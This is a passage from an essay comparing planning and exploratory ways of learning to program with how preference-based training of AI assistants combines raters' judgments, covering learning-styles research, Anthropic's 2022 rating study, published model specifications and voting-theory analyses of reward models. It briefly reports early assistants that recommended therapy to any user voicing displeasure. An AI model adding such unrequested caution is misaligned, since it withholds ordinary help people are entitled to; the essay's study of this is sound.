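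In these experiments, "tinkering" meant trying out the software to find out what it could do. Childs (2020), in *What helps girls enjoy their first steps in coding?*, uses the word in the same sense, contrasting a person who looks for the manual to an unfamiliar program with one who clicks on a few buttons to see what happens. *Designing for Tinkerability* uses it more broadly, for a playful, iterative way of making things in which people keep reassessing their goals. This broader meaning is much closer to bricolage.

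A bricoleur rearranges familiar materials, which is different from pressing an unexplained button and relying on a mechanism she can't see. Lisa, who avoided ready-made procedures, might well not have pressed the button. So a woman could be classed as soft in 1990 and as a reluctant tinkerer with spreadsheets without contradiction.

The spreadsheet studies still fit poorly with Turkle and Papert's account. The soft programmers they described liked playing with other people's programs, so one would expect women to click more than men, but they clicked less. The difference between men and women also shrank greatly after a short training programme that addressed women's confidence in their own ability, so it probably didn't come from a fixed trait.

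### Bricolage among professionals

Turkle and Papert found bricoleurs among expert programmers, and *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) found them among data scientists. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they choose a target variable, the quantity that a model learns to predict.

Under measurement theory, a researcher should decide what she wants to measure, design a test for it, and only then collect data. The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed mostly had to start from data that already existed. A hospital's records don't contain a column for "healthcare need", for example, so a data scientist might use the cost of a patient's care instead. The interviewees would try a stand-in like this and check whether it was valid, whether a model could predict it, and whether it was simple, affordable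 and usable elsewhere. If it failed, they swapped it for another, combined several outcomes into one, or sometimes abandoned the project. Guerdan and colleagues describe this as a dialogue with the data and call it bricolage, drawing partly on Turkle's later writing about programmers.

These interviews make it hard to argue that bricolage is for children, but they give less reason to think it is a trait. The data scientists improvised largely because they had to work with what was available, and some of them might have planned the whole project if they could have afforded a purpose-built survey. Anne and Alex, by contrast, knew the standard method and chose another. The interviews also don't show that bricolage produced better target variables than planning would have, and Guerdan and colleagues note that many failures in data science result from a badly chosen target.

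### The matching hypothesis

Much educational writing on style goes beyond the claim that people work differently. According to the matching hypothesis, people learn more when teaching fits their measured learning style, so a "visual" learner should get pictures and a "verbal" one should get text. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008), a review commissioned by a psychology journal, remains the standard criticism. It accepts that people have different aptitudes, and that they have preferences stable enough for a questionnaire to give similar answers on different days. Neither fact shows that teachers should teach people differently.

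To test whether teachers should match their methods to learners' styles, Pashler and colleagues call for an experiment in which researchers sort learners into groups by style, randomly assign the members of each group to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same test. The results support matching only if different methods work best for different groups, a pattern statisticians call a crossover interaction. The test scores below are invented to illustrate it.

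| Possible result | Hard group, taught to plan first | Hard group, taught in small steps | Soft group, taught to plan first | Soft group, taught in small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 80 | 65 | 60 | 75 |
| One method is best for everybody | 80 | 65 | 70 | 60 |
| One group gains and the other loses nothing | 80 | 80 | 60 | 75 |

Only the crossover would justify teaching the two groups differently on the grounds that each learns best in its own way. Pashler and colleagues searched a literature of several thousand articles and found only one study that even arguably showed it. In that study, Sternberg and colleagues (1999) gave gifted high-school students a psychology course that either did or did not suit their strongest ability. Students whose course suited them did better on two of three kinds of assessment, but this result came from only about a third of the 324 students, and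 the researchers had removed outliers without explaining why.

Better-designed experiments found no benefit from matching teaching to a person's style. Massa and Mayer (2006) gave students an electronics lesson with help screens in either words or pictures and sorted the students by nearly 20 different measures, none of which identified people who learned more from the matching kind of help. Cook and colleagues (2009) tested a distinction closer to hard and soft styles, dividing 123 hospital doctors in training into "sensing" and "intuitive" learners, roughly concrete and abstract thinkers. Sensing learners were expected to do better if they met a problem before the information needed to solve it, and intuitive learners if they met the information first, but the order made no such difference.

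Later reviews have mostly agreed. *Learning styles*, a guide from the Australian university ACU, reports that Peterson and Meissel (2015) combined 15 studies that classified learners as verbal or visual and as "wholistic" or analytic, and found that average gains from matching were close to zero. John Hattie and Timothy O'Leary examined 17 meta-analyses in 2025. Their abstract, reproduced in Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025), reports a negligible average effect (d = 0.04) in studies that tested matching.

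Hattie and O'Leary also found an average correlation of 0.24 in studies that simply related learning styles to achievement. They think much of this research confuses styles with strategies. One popular questionnaire asks people whether they like to break things down into parts when they learn. A student who says yes may be describing her personality or a useful technique that somebody taught her and that anyone can learn.

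Pooled results are sometimes larger. Across 21 experiments that matched teaching to the senses learners preferred, the average gain was about 0.3 standard deviations. But only about a quarter of their outcome measures showed a gain from matching for at least two styles. The average can be positive without a crossover. For example, everyone might learn better by reading than by listening, and readers might gain more from matching than listeners lose.

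The Education Endowment Foundation's *Learning styles*, a guide for British schools last updated in October 2025, gives no estimate of the size of any effect because its reviewers found no studies good enough to meet their criteria. They warned that learners' preferences change with the situation and over time, and that labelling pupils can give them an excuse for failing.

### How much guidance beginners need

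A separate objection to exploratory learning doesn't depend on types of people. Blikstein and colleagues mention Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) among the critics of teaching that leaves students to find things out through projects and inquiry. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argued that people can hold only a few new items in mind at once, and that a beginner who has to search for a solution has little of that capacity left for learning. Someone who studies a worked example can attend to why it works. The advantage of close guidance fades as learners acquire knowledge.

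If this is right, it challenges the practical case for pluralism, because it implies that one kind of teaching suits nearly all beginners whatever their style. Defenders of inquiry-based teaching, including Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007), replied that good versions of it include plenty of guidance, with teachers giving hints, breaking up the task and explaining things when students need them. Blikstein and colleagues argue instead that the economy now needs people who can solve complex problems. That may be a reason to want students to be able to explore eventually, but it doesn't follow that beginners should start by exploring.

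The dispute is partly about what counts as exploration. In the example of the houses, Reply B gives the beginner a good deal of guidance but still leaves her something to discover. Reply A could serve as a worked example, but only if she studies it instead of pasting it in. Turkle and Papert's bricoleurs needed permission to build in their own order, and a teacher can give that permission without leaving them to struggle. The teacher can also take account of each student's prior knowledge, which Pashler and colleagues regard as one of the differences between learners that do affect which teaching works best.

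### Pluralism without types

The failure of the matching hypothesis doesn't refute epistemological pluralism, which requires a teacher to accept good work that students have done in different ways. Only matching requires her to find out each student's type and then decide how that student will learn. Lisa needed her teachers to stop telling her to use the library procedures, and they could have done that without a questionnaire identifying her as a soft programmer.

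Pluralism also needs a weaker experimental result. Suppose researchers compared a course that insists on planning with one that accepts either approach. Turkle and Papert would be right if soft students did better in the more open course and hard students did no worse, which is the pattern in the last row of the table. This pattern has no crossover, and nobody has to sort the students because everyone can take the open course. Pashler and colleagues agree in a footnote that such a result could matter in practice, although they found no examples of it in the research on learning styles. They also warn against concluding that every version of the learning-styles idea has failed, since researchers have never tested many of them. The version that pluralism needs, which would measure whether students stay in computing, seems to be one of the untested ones.

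A plan to sort an AI assistant's users into types is much harder to justify. It would need types that last, a reliable way to detect them, and evidence that people do better with replies matched to their type. The types in Taveter and Lepp's study didn't last through one course, edit size can't distinguish Victoria's experiment from a guess, and matching has a poor record in classrooms.

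## What raters judge when they rate helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers who don't sort users into types still have to decide which replies to reward, and in preference-based training they rely on raters. A rating is usually one choice between two replies at one point in a conversation. If a rater reads the beginner's request for a row of houses and picks the finished program, the record contains the request, the two replies and the rater's choice.

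Nobody records the rater's reason. The rater may have thought that beginners learn well from complete programs, that forty lines showed more effort than six, or simply that the request was for a row of houses and only Reply A drew one. Nobody records whether the beginner could explain a loop the next day or later change the roof without help, or what she would have tried next. These gaps matter more for Reply B, because most of its value comes after the beginner changes the 4 to a 3. The rater chooses before anyone has done so and can only predict the result, though a rater who has taught programming may predict it well.

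A rater's choice also gives no information about replies the model didn't write. If both replies are finished programs and the rater prefers the tidier one, the reward model learns something about tidiness but not whether a six-line start would have been better than either.

Some raters may not need the help they are judging, such as the contractors who ranked replies to other people's requests for InstructGPT. Others judge replies to their own requests. The 2024 preprint of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in LLMs* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2025) describes how ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs up or down and sometimes choose between two replies. These users know whether they wanted a picture or a lesson, but they too usually judge a reply before they have done much with it. People who give feedback may also differ from those who don't.

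### How Anthropic collected ratings in 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is an early and unusually detailed account of rating from Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude. Anthropic has since changed the methods it describes a good deal, so the paper is a historical case rather than a guide to how companies train assistants now.

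Crowdworkers, people who do paid tasks online, held conversations with a model. At each of the model's turns, the crowdworker saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The crowdworkers were rating answers to their own requests, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger meant. But they made those requests because they were paid to, so someone who asked for help with a cover letter may not have been applying for a job.

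Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method rather than define good behaviour, and they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. They did tell the crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful". In their longer instructions, they described a good reply as a thoughtful and honest attempt either to help directly or to draw out information that would make it easier to help later. They added that someone who asked for something practical would want a concise response without irrelevant questions. In one example, a person asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat, and the assistant asks for a more detailed description of the pets. Bai and colleagues marked this reply down as friendly but indirect.

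It is hard to tell which way these instructions would have pushed a rater in the houses example. Reply B is concise, but a rater could easily call it indirect, since the beginner asked for a row of houses and got a square. The data can't settle this, because Bai and colleagues never told crowdworkers to test the model's programming, thought most of them knew little about it, and collected very few conversations about code.

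The researchers chose which crowdworkers to keep working with from among the most prolific, about 20 people who had produced some 80 per cent of the data, and judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were. They conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges of replies. They didn't select anyone for agreeing with their own judgments, and when they checked later, crowdworkers and researchers agreed on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50.

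One side experiment by Bai and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the conjecture. They had crowdworkers review each other's conversations and found that how well people reviewed was a poor guide to how well they wrote their own. They considered all of these measures noisy, so the doubt is mild. If writing and judging are separate skills, selecting for lively conversation may have produced a rich set of requests without especially good ratings.

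The longer instructions warned crowdworkers that the model often invented websites, but the crowdworkers still often preferred replies with links that didn't work, which they could have detected with one click. The effect of a reply on what somebody learns is even less likely to have influenced their choices, because it takes days or weeks to observe.

### Two datasets and one score

Bai and colleagues collected judgments of harmlessness separately from those of helpfulness. For the harmlessness task, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more* harmful of its two replies. In training, the less harmful reply counted as the better one. In total, the researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

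They trained reward models, which they call preference models, on different mixtures of the two datasets and tested how often each model scored the better reply higher. Models trained on only one dataset did significantly worse than chance on the other. A model trained only on helpfulness will give a high score to good advice about robbing a bank, and one trained only on harmlessness may score a refusal above a useful answer.

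Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons learned to judge both qualities, and larger models did so more easily. When Bai and colleagues weighted each harmlessness comparison ten times as heavily in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in their smallest model but by only 1.5 per cent in their largest. They suggest that a model trained on both may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the reply by the standard for that kind.

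Bai and colleagues turned the many judgments into one metric when they fitted a single preference model to the pooled comparisons. Until then they had two datasets and a record of each choice. The model gave each reply one number, which they used directly as the reward. They admit that there was "no good reason" to do so except that earlier researchers had, and they thought it might be better to penalise bad behaviour more heavily. They gave the penalty for moving away from the starting model a weight of only 0.001, so it did very little to limit how far training could move the assistant towards whatever the score favoured.

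The success of the mixed models shows that a single score can combine more than one standard if the prompt makes clear which one applies. The standard is clear when someone asks for help with a robbery, but not when the beginner asks for a row of houses. A single score is therefore more likely to disadvantage exploratory users by merging different people's ideas of helpfulness, when the prompt doesn't indicate which one applies, than by merging helpfulness with harmlessness.

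The harmlessness data also show that raters' choices can identify bad replies without showing what a good one would look like. Some of Anthropic's early assistants recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues traced this to their decision to have crowdworkers pick the worse reply. Conversations kept moving in a harmful direction, so the model saw many examples of what to avoid but hardly any of a skilful response, such as explaining why a request was harmful and trying to talk the person out of it. A dataset with no good examples of exploratory help would have a similar gap.

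### Written specifications

By 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had published long descriptions of how they wanted their assistants to behave. Anthropic's description, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes helpfulness from naive instruction-following and from pleasing the user. Anthropic wants Claude to consider what a person is asking for right now, the deeper goal behind the request, and standards the person would expect without mentioning them, such as staying in the same programming language. It also wants Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions and to give weight to their long-term wellbeing.

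Askell and colleagues regard reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. This changes if the person has expressed a wish to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. In the houses example, "I've just started learning to program" is some evidence of such a wish, which favours Reply B. But Askell and colleagues also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and they want Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Briefly asking the beginner whether she would rather have the finished street or build it herself might be better than either reply.

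Askell and colleagues' guidance on reliance distinguishes people who want an answer from people who want to learn. This differs from the distinction between hard and soft approaches. Lisa and her teachers all wanted her to learn and disagreed only about how. An assistant could follow the guidance and still repeat her teachers' mistake by teaching every learner to plan first and black-box everything.

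According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, combines a few hard rules that nobody can override with a larger set of defaults, which are best guesses for when users and developers have expressed no preference. Users can change the tone, depth and format of replies. A hint can change defaults about style, but a user has to ask explicitly to change defaults about truthfulness. A beginner who writes "one small step at a time, please" is therefore entitled to something like Reply B. A beginner who expresses no preference gets the default, and OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intentions.

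Both documents describe behaviour the companies are aiming for. Askell and colleagues concede that Claude may not always live up to theirs, and OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do. In 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. The two documents are good evidence of what the companies want from their assistants but weaker evidence of what the reward measures, especially since OpenAI deliberately leaves training details out of the Model Spec.

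### AI raters, rubrics and automatic checks

Companies increasingly use language models as raters. In the basic method, a developer gives a model instructions and two candidate replies, and the model names the one it prefers (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, 2025). Researchers have estimated that this costs about a tenth as much as paying people. Anthropic reports in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude itself uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

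An AI rater can apply the same written standard to every comparison, so the result depends less on the opinions of a few dozen crowdworkers. But it has no more information about the beginner than a human rater does, because it reads the same request and chooses before she has tried anything. Developers could instruct it to consider what a beginner would learn from each reply, but it would be predicting this, as a human rater would, and somebody would have to check the predictions against real learners.

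Another option is to score each reply on several attributes, using a rubric. The idea isn't new. González Barman and colleagues quote OpenAI's instructions to the InstructGPT contractors, who gave each reply a mark from 1 to 7 and labelled it for things like violent content before they ranked the replies. But it was the rankings that trained the reward model. A rubric that does feed into the reward needs a rule for combining the marks. Suppose a rater gives Reply A 9 out of 10 for completeness and 4 for helping a beginner learn, and gives Reply B the reverse. With equal weights they tie at 6.5. If completeness counts for 60 per cent, Reply A wins by 7 to 6. The rubric makes the trade-off visible, which is an improvement on a bare choice, but a fixed set of weights still settles it the same way for everybody. (The "decision rubrics" in the Model Spec are something else, namely lists of considerations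 to help a model in unclear cases.)

Tasks that a computer can check don't need a rater, but training on them can also affect how an assistant presents its work. OpenAI used to advise its models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, and it reports that newer models learn to do so through reinforcement learning. They presumably learn this because working through the steps leads to more correct answers. If so, an assistant can develop a habit that looks like good teaching even though nobody measured whether users learned anything during its training.

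The phrase "one rater-defined notion of helpfulness" fairly described Anthropic's helpfulness data in 2022, although Bai and colleagues' instructions supplied part of the definition. It fits practice in 2026 less well, because company staff now write much of the definition, AI raters apply at least some of it, and automatic checks replace raters for some tasks. "One" still fits better than "rater-defined", since each company publishes a single target for its general-purpose assistants. That target allows for differences between users, but neither company has published enough about its rewards to show how well training preserves those differences.

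### Two philosophical critiques

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that RLHF can't make AI systems safe or ethical by itself, partly because developers have never properly defined "helpful, honest and harmless". They criticise Bai and colleagues for leaving crowdworkers to interpret these terms, which they expect to lead to inconsistent standards. They cite experiments by Wu and Aji (2025) in which answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A bias against short answers would put Reply B at a disadvantage. The complaint about definitions is slightly unfair to Bai and colleagues, whose longer instructions were fairly specific, and it applies less to companies that have since published detailed specifications.

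A second criticism is more relevant to exploratory users. According to Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, developers often equate being helpful with not being evasive, which reduces help to doing what the request states and overlooks help that goes beyond the request or questions it. Reply B offers this kind of help. It gives the beginner less than she asked for, but what it gives may serve her better. Askell and colleagues seem to accept the criticism, since they want Claude to look for the goal behind a request. OpenAI is more cautious. It wants its models to follow users' instructions within limits, and it worries that otherwise it would be deciding for everyone what is good for them. Both positions have drawbacks. For example, an assistant that turned every request for code into a lesson would frustrate someone who needed the picture by tomorrow.

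Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also cite research suggesting that data workers tend to give the ratings they think their employers want. Robin did much the same for her teaching fellow. If raters behave this way, recruiting a more varied group won't make the ratings more varied. AI raters don't solve this problem, because their developers tell them what to prefer, but anyone who can read the instructions knows whose standard they apply.

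As one remedy, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues mention hindsight simulation, a method from Liang and colleagues (2025) in which evaluators see the simulated consequences of an interaction before they give feedback. In the houses example, a rater would learn what the beginner did with each reply before choosing between them. This addresses the biggest gap in an ordinary rating if the simulated beginner behaves like a real one.

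González Barman and colleagues are more optimistic about RLHF and want to make it pluralistic. They draw on feminist philosophers of science, who argue that groups produce more reliable knowledge when they include people from different social positions and organise criticism well. Their example is primatology, where researchers emphasised the role of males in shaping social hierarchies until more women entered the field and noticed what the females were doing. González Barman and colleagues propose that developers recruit more varied raters, let diverse panels write the instructions, and try several reward models instead of one.

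They are mainly concerned with culture, values and social position. They mention "cognitive diversity" as one of several further dimensions that might matter, and note that some of these are hard to measure. Turkle and Papert's distinction between planners and bricoleurs would presumably count as cognitive diversity, but the trouble with sorting students by their edits suggests that recruiting equal numbers of each would be difficult. Equal numbers might not help anyway, because a rater who likes to tinker could still prefer a finished program when she imagines what a stranger needs.

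Another of their suggestions avoids this problem. Developers could ask some raters to judge from a left-wing point of view and others from a conservative one, instead of asking every rater for a balanced judgment. Developers could do the same with ways of working, asking some raters to judge the replies as someone who wants the picture tomorrow and others as someone who wants to build it piece by piece. The raters wouldn't have to be tinkerers themselves. However, the separate judgments would be useful only if developers kept them apart when fitting the reward model.

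### The case for a shared standard

Pluralists have to answer the objection that developers can't avoid choosing some common standard. OpenAI argues for a public one. It says that greater intelligence won't determine which trade-offs between values a model should make, and that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would make all such decisions and nobody outside could debate them. With a written standard, people can tell whether a behaviour they dislike is a fault in training or something the company intended, and they can argue for changing it.

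This is a good argument for writing the standard down, and neither critique gives a reason to reject it. González Barman and colleagues want a minimum ethical framework that excludes racist and sexist values, and suggest basing it on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Turkle and Papert also had a minimum standard, since they expected a program to work.

Developers can set a shared standard that every reply must be truthful and every program must run, and still leave open whether learners should start from a plan. An examiner can likewise require a correct proof without insisting on a particular method. But developers can't stay neutral when a user expresses no preference, because any default, whether giving Reply A, giving Reply B or asking a question first, will favour some beginners over others.

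So it matters who chooses the defaults. When OpenAI released a new version of the Model Spec in 2025, it reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules, but acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Beginners would be especially useful in such a study if researchers asked for their opinions a few weeks after they received help, when they could judge what they had learned as well as what they had liked.

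## How one reward score combines raters who disagree

Training on ratings produces a default even if nobody chooses one. When raters disagree about two replies to the same request, the fitted score still ranks one above the other, and the rest of training favors the higher-scoring reply.

Suppose 70 per cent of raters are planners and 30 per cent are explorers. Each rater judges the two replies to the request for a row of houses by how much they would help someone who works the way the rater does. The values below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

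| | Reply A (finished program) | Reply B (six-line start) |
|---|---|---|
| Planners, 70 per cent | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Explorers, 30 per cent | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Each rater picks the reply they value more, so Reply A wins the ratings by 70 to 30. But Reply B does more good on average. If everyone got Reply B instead of Reply A, each planner would lose 0.1 and each explorer would gain 0.7.

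Comparing the replies by their averages assumes that users divide in the same proportions as raters, and that 0.1 means as much to a planner as to an explorer. Someone who doubts that benefits can be compared between people this way has no reason to call Reply B better, and their only reason to call Reply A better is that more people picked it.

### Working style as hidden context

The usual account of reward modelling gives each reply to a prompt a single value, u(a), which raters report imperfectly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) replaced this with u(a, z), where a is the reply and z is the hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rating but is not given to the reward model. This could include the rater's identity, the day of the week, the instructions the rater was following, or a lapse of attention. The reward model has to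 give each reply one score, even though the raters' choices it learns from also depended on z.

In the houses example, z is whether the rater was judging as a planner or as an explorer. The mathematics doesn't require this to be a lasting trait. The 30 per cent could be a fixed group of people or the share of ratings that people made while they felt like tinkering, so the theory is consistent with the finding that students' types don't last through a course. But the theory does require the style to affect the choice. If a tinkerer picks the finished program because she thinks strangers want one, her rating adds to Reply A's majority.

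Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical company that trains an assistant to help high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which replies they find helpful, including some that describe the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less often. Richer students get slightly more useful replies, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college. Family income is an easier case than working style because it seldom changes from day to day and the company could ask about it.

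### Why the score follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses the scores to predict how often each reply will beat each other reply. If a reply wins 70 per cent of its comparisons but its current score implies only 60 per cent, raising the score would make the raters' choices more probable. The fitting therefore continues until each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the replies end up in the order of their actual win rates. Adding a small penalty on large scores makes the two rates differ slightly but doesn't change the order. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual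 win rates to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament scoring.

With only two replies, the Borda count gives the same result as majority rule, so Reply A wins. With more replies, the results can differ. Suppose there is also a Reply C, a twenty-line program that draws one house and offers no suggestions, and every rater values it at 0.5. All the raters prefer Reply B to Reply C, but only the planners prefer Reply A to Reply C. On average, Reply A wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and Reply B wins 65 per cent, so Reply A is still ahead. If a near-copy of Reply C with different variable names is then added, Reply A still wins 70 per cent, but Reply B rises to about 77 per cent and takes the lead, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

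Near-copies are common because a language model often writes the same answer in slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others. Halpern and colleagues also note that the Borda count favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that divide them, which critics see as a preference for blandness. This could help or hurt exploratory users. Reply B benefits because planners like it nearly as much as Reply A, but an exploratory reply that planners hated would do badly.

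Developers can also change the rule without meaning to. According to Halpern and colleagues, many of them replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. The ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each reply wins. Reply A beats all three rivals by 70 to 30, while Reply B beats only Reply C and its copy, so Reply A ranks first again. Planners could also put Reply A first under the Borda count by pretending to like Reply B least, though a paid rater would need to know a lot about training to try this.

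The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward model that can give every reply whatever score fits best. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so improving one score can worsen another. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a simple linear reward model can score one reply below another even when every rater prefers the first. The Borda count therefore describes an idealised reward model, and real ones may depart from it.

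### What a comparison leaves out

In the two-reply example, a different voting rule would not help much, because the ratings don't contain the information needed to find the better reply. A second population could also be 70 per cent planners, but with planners who value Reply A at 0.9 and Reply B at 0.2, and explorers who value them at 0.6 and 0.7. Reply A would again win by 70 to 30, but it would now be much better on average, at 0.81 against 0.35. Anyone who sees only the choices can't tell the two populations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a pair of populations like these to prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many it has.

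A comparison records which reply a person prefers but not how strongly, so the planners' gap of 0.1 counts as much as the explorers' gap of 0.7. The Borda count depends only on how each person ranks the replies, so it tends to give too little weight to strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this isn't always a fault, since it could be dangerous to cater to whichever group has the most extreme preferences.

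They also proved that the fitted score still ranks replies by average value when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, independently of the others. Raters who are sometimes tired and misjudge replies at random would meet this condition. Working style doesn't, because it affects the two replies in opposite directions. Explorers value Reply A 0.42 below its average and Reply B 0.14 above its average.

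Slightly richer data could recover some of what is missing. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons from each rater, instead of one, are enough to work out what types of rater there are and how common each is. Other researchers use the time that a rater takes to decide. A planner who values the replies at 0.8 and 0.7 would probably hesitate longer than an explorer who values them at 0.2 and 0.9. (A slow answer could also mean that the rater was reading forty lines of code.)

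### From a majority to near-certainty

Once the score favours Reply A, training makes it much more common than its share of the ratings. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, analysed the case of two replies, one of which a share p of raters prefer. Under the best possible policy, that reply's probability is proportional to

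π₀(y) · p^(1/β)

where π₀(y) is again the starting model's probability for it and β is the weight of the penalty. The same formula applies to the other reply, with 1 − p in place of p.

With β at 0.1, the policy raises each share to the tenth power. If the two replies start out equally likely, this gives the ratio of about 4,800 to 1 mentioned earlier, so Reply A appears about 99.98 per cent of the time. Even if the starting model had offered Reply B 99 times out of 100, the trained assistant would give Reply A about 98 per cent of the time.

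Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between ten and a hundred. These figures apply to a fully optimised policy. Developers often stop training earlier, so the shift in a real assistant may be smaller, but it would go in the same direction.

As a remedy, Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts. One keeps the assistant's replies close to what the starting model might have written, and the other rewards variety, with a weight called α. If α is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either reply, the assistant gives Reply A 70 per cent of the time and Reply B 30 per cent.

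That matches the split in the population without matching each reply to the person who prefers it. A planner gets Reply A 70 per cent of the time and an explorer gets Reply B 30 per cent of the time, so only 58 per cent of users get the reply they prefer. If everyone got Reply A, 70 per cent would. Average value still rises, from 0.62 to about 0.66, because the explorers who happen to get Reply B gain so much.

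Variety is more useful to someone who can try many replies and check which one is right than to a beginner who reads only one. Slocum and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems, giving a small model up to 128 attempts at each. Standard training did best on the easy and medium problems, but on the hardest ones the more varied model overtook it given enough attempts.

### How much average value training can lose

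In the houses example, giving everyone Reply A causes a modest loss: the average value is 0.62 when it could have been 0.76, a ratio of about 1.23. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how large this ratio can get. It defines a method's distortion as the largest possible ratio between the best average value any permitted policy could achieve and the average value the method achieves, given unlimited ratings.

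Their raters are less decisive than the planners and explorers. Each rater gives every reply a value u between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal version of the Bradley-Terry formula, with η(u(A) − u(B)) in place of the difference between scores. Here η measures how reliably people pick the reply they value more. Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but their β is unrelated to the penalty. With η at 5, a rater who values one reply at 1 and the other at 0 picks the one they value more over 99 per cent of the time. If the values differ by only 0.1, that falls to about 62 per cent.

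This kind of inconsistency is helpful because it shows how strongly people feel. With η at 5, planners often pick Reply B because they care little which reply they get, while explorers pick it 97 per cent of the time. Reply B then wins the ratings by about 56 to 44. Reply A wins only when η is above about 9. Perfectly consistent choices no longer show how strongly people feel, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. The 70–30 result therefore depends on planners always picking Reply A even though they hardly care, and real raters may not behave that way.

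Even with these inconsistent raters, some loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is about 2.5 when η is 5. To see why, suppose that a fifth of users value one unusual reply at 1 and everything else at 0. The other four-fifths value the unusual reply at 0 and everything else at 0.1. With η at 5, the minority nearly always pick the unusual reply and the majority pick against it only slightly more often than not, so every comparison comes out almost exactly even. The ratings give no clue that the unusual reply is worth 0.20 on average and the others only 0.08.

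The table gives approximate bounds for large η. The last column applies when the policy must stay within a fixed distance of the starting model.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on distance | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least η/2 | at least η/2 |
| Nash learning | η/2 | η/2 |
| RLHF | between η and η²/4 | can grow exponentially with η, or have no bound at all |

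Nash learning from human feedback sets up a game between two policies instead of scoring each reply. A policy wins a round if raters prefer its reply, and the method looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat more than half the time. This gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, but with decisive planners the method would still pick Reply A over Reply B, because Reply A wins by 70 to 30. It would also pick Reply A after Reply C and its copy are added, since Reply A beats them too. In that case, ordinary reward modelling picks Reply B and does better than Nash learning.

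The exponential result for RLHF comes from an unusual setup. One reply appears in nearly all of the comparisons, but the starting model hardly ever writes it. Two other replies get their scores mostly from comparisons with this common reply. Because the policy has to stay close to the starting model, training can effectively shift probability only between those two. One of them can win slightly more often against the common reply because a tiny minority of raters value it highly. Training then moves nearly all the probability to that reply, even though the other is worth far more on average.

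Haghtalab later defended RLHF with Oko, Ulichney and others in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which examined this mismatch between the comparisons and the starting model's own replies. They analysed a version of RLHF that clips rewards, cutting off extreme scores, and they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the subtitle. If they are right, developers could avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons between replies that the model writes. Anthropic already did this when its crowdworkers chose between two replies from the model they were talking to.

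Measured losses can be much smaller than the exponentially growing bounds. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees, trained each method on one simulated comparison per person, and tested it on ratings they had set aside. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, so the best single policy for that group would have been worth 28 per cent more to its members. The result may not hold for other groups, such as beginners learning to program.

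### Four possible culprits

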